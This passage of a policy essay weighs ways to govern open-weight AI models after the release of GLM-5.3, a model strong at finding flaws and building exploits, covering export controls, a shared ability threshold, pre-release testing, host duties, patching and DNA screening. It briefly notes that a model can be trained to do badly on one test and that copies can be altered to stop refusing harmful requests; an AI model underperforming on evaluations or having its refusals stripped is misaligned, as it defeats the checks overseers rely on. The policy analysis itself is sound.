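The draft also names specific abilities, which fit GLM-5.3 better. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), the draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. GLM-5.3 finds flaws and builds programs that exploit them, so officials could plausibly have put it in either category. The ban would have prevented Z.ai from publishing the model, while the effect of the licence requirement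 would have depended on how strictly officials treated open releases.

China has promised that its proposed AI export controls will be lenient. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that companies could export open-source AI technology once they had registered it, and that the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Companies could also still sell hosted access through an API without restriction. But a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would need an export licence, and approval might not be automatic. The draft is thus easier on a company that publishes its weights than on one that delivers them to a single foreign customer. This makes sense as industrial policy, but it is close to backwards as a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

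The draft would still have given officials notice of GLM-5.3 and a legal ground to stop it, which makes it the most promising of these measures in theory. So far, it supports Webster's view that Beijing is undecided at least as well as it supports the prediction of tiers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the interim registration system was in force. But that model had reduced hacking abilities, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest Qwen, so some companies may have become more careful before anyone ordered them to.

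### What the United States and China have agreed

After Trump met Xi in Washington in September, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither limits what a company may publish, so they would not have required Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3 even if they had been in place before its release. The channel could help after an attack, for example if investigators in one country needed to report that a criminal group was using models from the other.

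The American and Chinese governments both have a reason to go further. A model good enough to attack American hospitals can also attack Chinese ones, and neither government can recall it once its weights are published. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. The difficulty is writing a rule that each government would trust the other to follow.

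#### A shared threshold

The two countries would first have to agree on which models to keep from open release. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a limit on it could miss models like GLM-5.3. A threshold based on ability would work better, provided both sides measured ability the same way.

If governments banned publication of any model that scored above 53% on ExploitBench, whether a model was banned could depend on who tested it. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, but CAISI, whose scores run slightly lower, might have given it about 52%. The rule would need one agreed testing procedure and probably a margin, with closer examination of any model that scored near the limit. It would also need several tests, because a developer can train a model to do badly on one.

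#### Testing before release

Chinese and American developers would be reluctant to give unpublished weights to an institute in the other country. But a developer that intends to publish its weights in two weeks gives up little by showing them to a foreign evaluator early. Secrecy matters only if the model fails the evaluation and the weights stay unpublished, because the evaluator's government would then have seen a dangerous model that nobody else has.

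Each government could instead test its own country's models and share the results, or let the other side test them through hosted access. Hosted access protects the weights, but evaluators could then test only how a model behaves as shipped, not what it could do after retraining. That is a serious omission for open-weight models. A third country that both sides trust might run the retraining tests on its own secure machines, though neither government has proposed this.

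#### Detecting a breach

Breaches of an agreement restricting open-weight releases would be easier to notice than breaches of most arms agreements. A country can hide a training run, but an open-weight release has little effect unless people know where to download it. However, governments would detect a breach only after the weights were published, which cannot be reversed, so the penalties would have to be severe enough to deter developers from publishing them.

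Developers or governments might also publish a model anonymously, much as GLM-5.3-Flash first appeared on OpenRouter under another name. A government could instead claim that a deliberate release was a theft. Experts might well identify the model's source by comparing its structure and behavior with those of known models, but they would need time and would rarely be certain.

A limit agreed by only two countries would not be enough, because Mistral publishes very large models from France and other countries could follow. China is also using its models to build goodwill abroad. Twenty-nine countries joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members in Shanghai in July, and China's commerce ministry has promised members easier access to Chinese AI technology. A common limit on publication would have to let China keep sharing its models, so it would probably cover only the few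 abilities that both sides fear.

### Duties on hubs and hosts

Governments can also regulate the companies that distribute and run published models. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so American law could require it to delay listing a model until it has undergone a basic test, or to remove copies that have been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Removing copies would not end access, but it would hinder people who look for a dangerous model on impulse, and they probably far outnumber skilled attackers.

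Cloud hosts are a better target for regulation because GLM-5.3 is too large for most people to run themselves, so many users rely on a company to run it. A government could require these companies to check requests, keep records and close attackers' accounts, as the developers of closed models do. Z.ai's licence already requires a security review from the very largest hosts. A government rule could cover smaller hosts too and would not leave the decision to the developer.

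Such a rule would have changed some of GLM-5.3's consequences. Attackers would have had to rent bare chips and install the model themselves, or use a host in a country without the rule. Governments could ask companies that rent out large numbers of chips to verify their customers, but it would be hard to see what a customer was running without inspecting private data. Inspection would take away some of the privacy that draws honest users to open weights, so a rule based on identity and scale seems better than one that requires hosts to read everything.

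### Faster patching

Fixing software flaws faster would have done the most good against GLM-5.3, and it would not have required Z.ai's cooperation. When the company announced the model on August 14, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws it said it had found, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects, which is normal and sensible for unrepaired flaws. But two weeks later anyone could download the model and use it to look for the same flaws, whether or not the maintainers had fixed them.

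Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and more reports of flaws do not help those who have no time to read them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. This would help against every attacker, including one who uses no AI. The bill would also renew a law that lets companies share information about threats, and have auditors examine how well AI companies protect their weights.

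Access to a model does not get fixes tested or installed, so governments could pay engineers to test and install them in software that public services rely on, and could set deadlines for their own agencies to install them. They could also ask developers to notify national cybersecurity agencies before publishing a model with strong hacking abilities. Two weeks' warning of GLM-5.3 would not have been enough time to make every repair, but agencies could have started with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

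### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening belongs on the list because the next open-weight model that alarms people may help with pathogens, and patches don't protect against pathogens. It would have made no difference to the main worry about GLM-5.3, which was hacking.

Most people who wanted to build a virus would have to order pieces of its DNA from a company that makes them. The company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A government can require these checks by law and send test orders to see whether companies comply. Screening works the same way whichever model advised the customer, so it doesn't depend on catching every release.

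Screening of DNA orders has to be nearly universal, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. An attacker might also split an order among several companies or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Suppliers could share information about suspicious orders, and manufacturers could build screening into the machines. These measures take time to arrange across many countries, so governments should start before a frightening test result appears.

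### Would restrictions entrench the largest companies?

Axios reports that David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration, and other critics warn that stricter scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture. Rules made in the name of safety would then protect the companies that can best afford to follow them. The suspicion is natural because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models and have both warned officials about them.

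The danger is greatest when a law is vague. Axios pointed out over the summer that the United States had no detailed safety standards even for its own models. A large company can hire lawyers to argue about what "safe" means, while a start-up may give up on publishing. A good rule would therefore apply only to models that exceed a published threshold for a named ability, such as building working exploits, and developers could publish anything below it without asking permission. Government institutes could test models at public expense and within a fixed time, so a small developer would wait weeks and face no large bill.

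This does not fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to draw the line, and companies will lobby over where it goes. But having no rule also favours one company, the developer most willing to take risks. That developer then decides for everyone, and people who never used its model bear some of the harm.

### Dependence on foreign models

The second objection is that restrictions would cut people off from models they need, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese for now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that he would be "very worried" as a researcher if the United States blocked access to all the Chinese models. A ban based on nationality would hurt him, while anyone willing to ignore it could keep their copies. He would keep access to nearly all of these models if governments instead applied the same test to models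 from every country.

People who favour restrictions reply that dependence is itself a risk. China's October draft showed that Beijing may decide which future models foreigners get, and Shivam notes the uncertainty this creates for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Qwen. A change of policy would not take away the weights these businesses already have, but it could deny them the next version. Closed American models carry a similar risk, since foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June.

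*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. Good alternatives would reduce dependence on Chinese models, and honest users who switched would be better protected against hijacking and leaks. Other countries could support safer models for their own languages and public services. Attackers would have no reason to switch, because someone who wants to break into a hospital's systems will choose whichever model is best at it. Governments that fund safer models would therefore still need to pay for patches.
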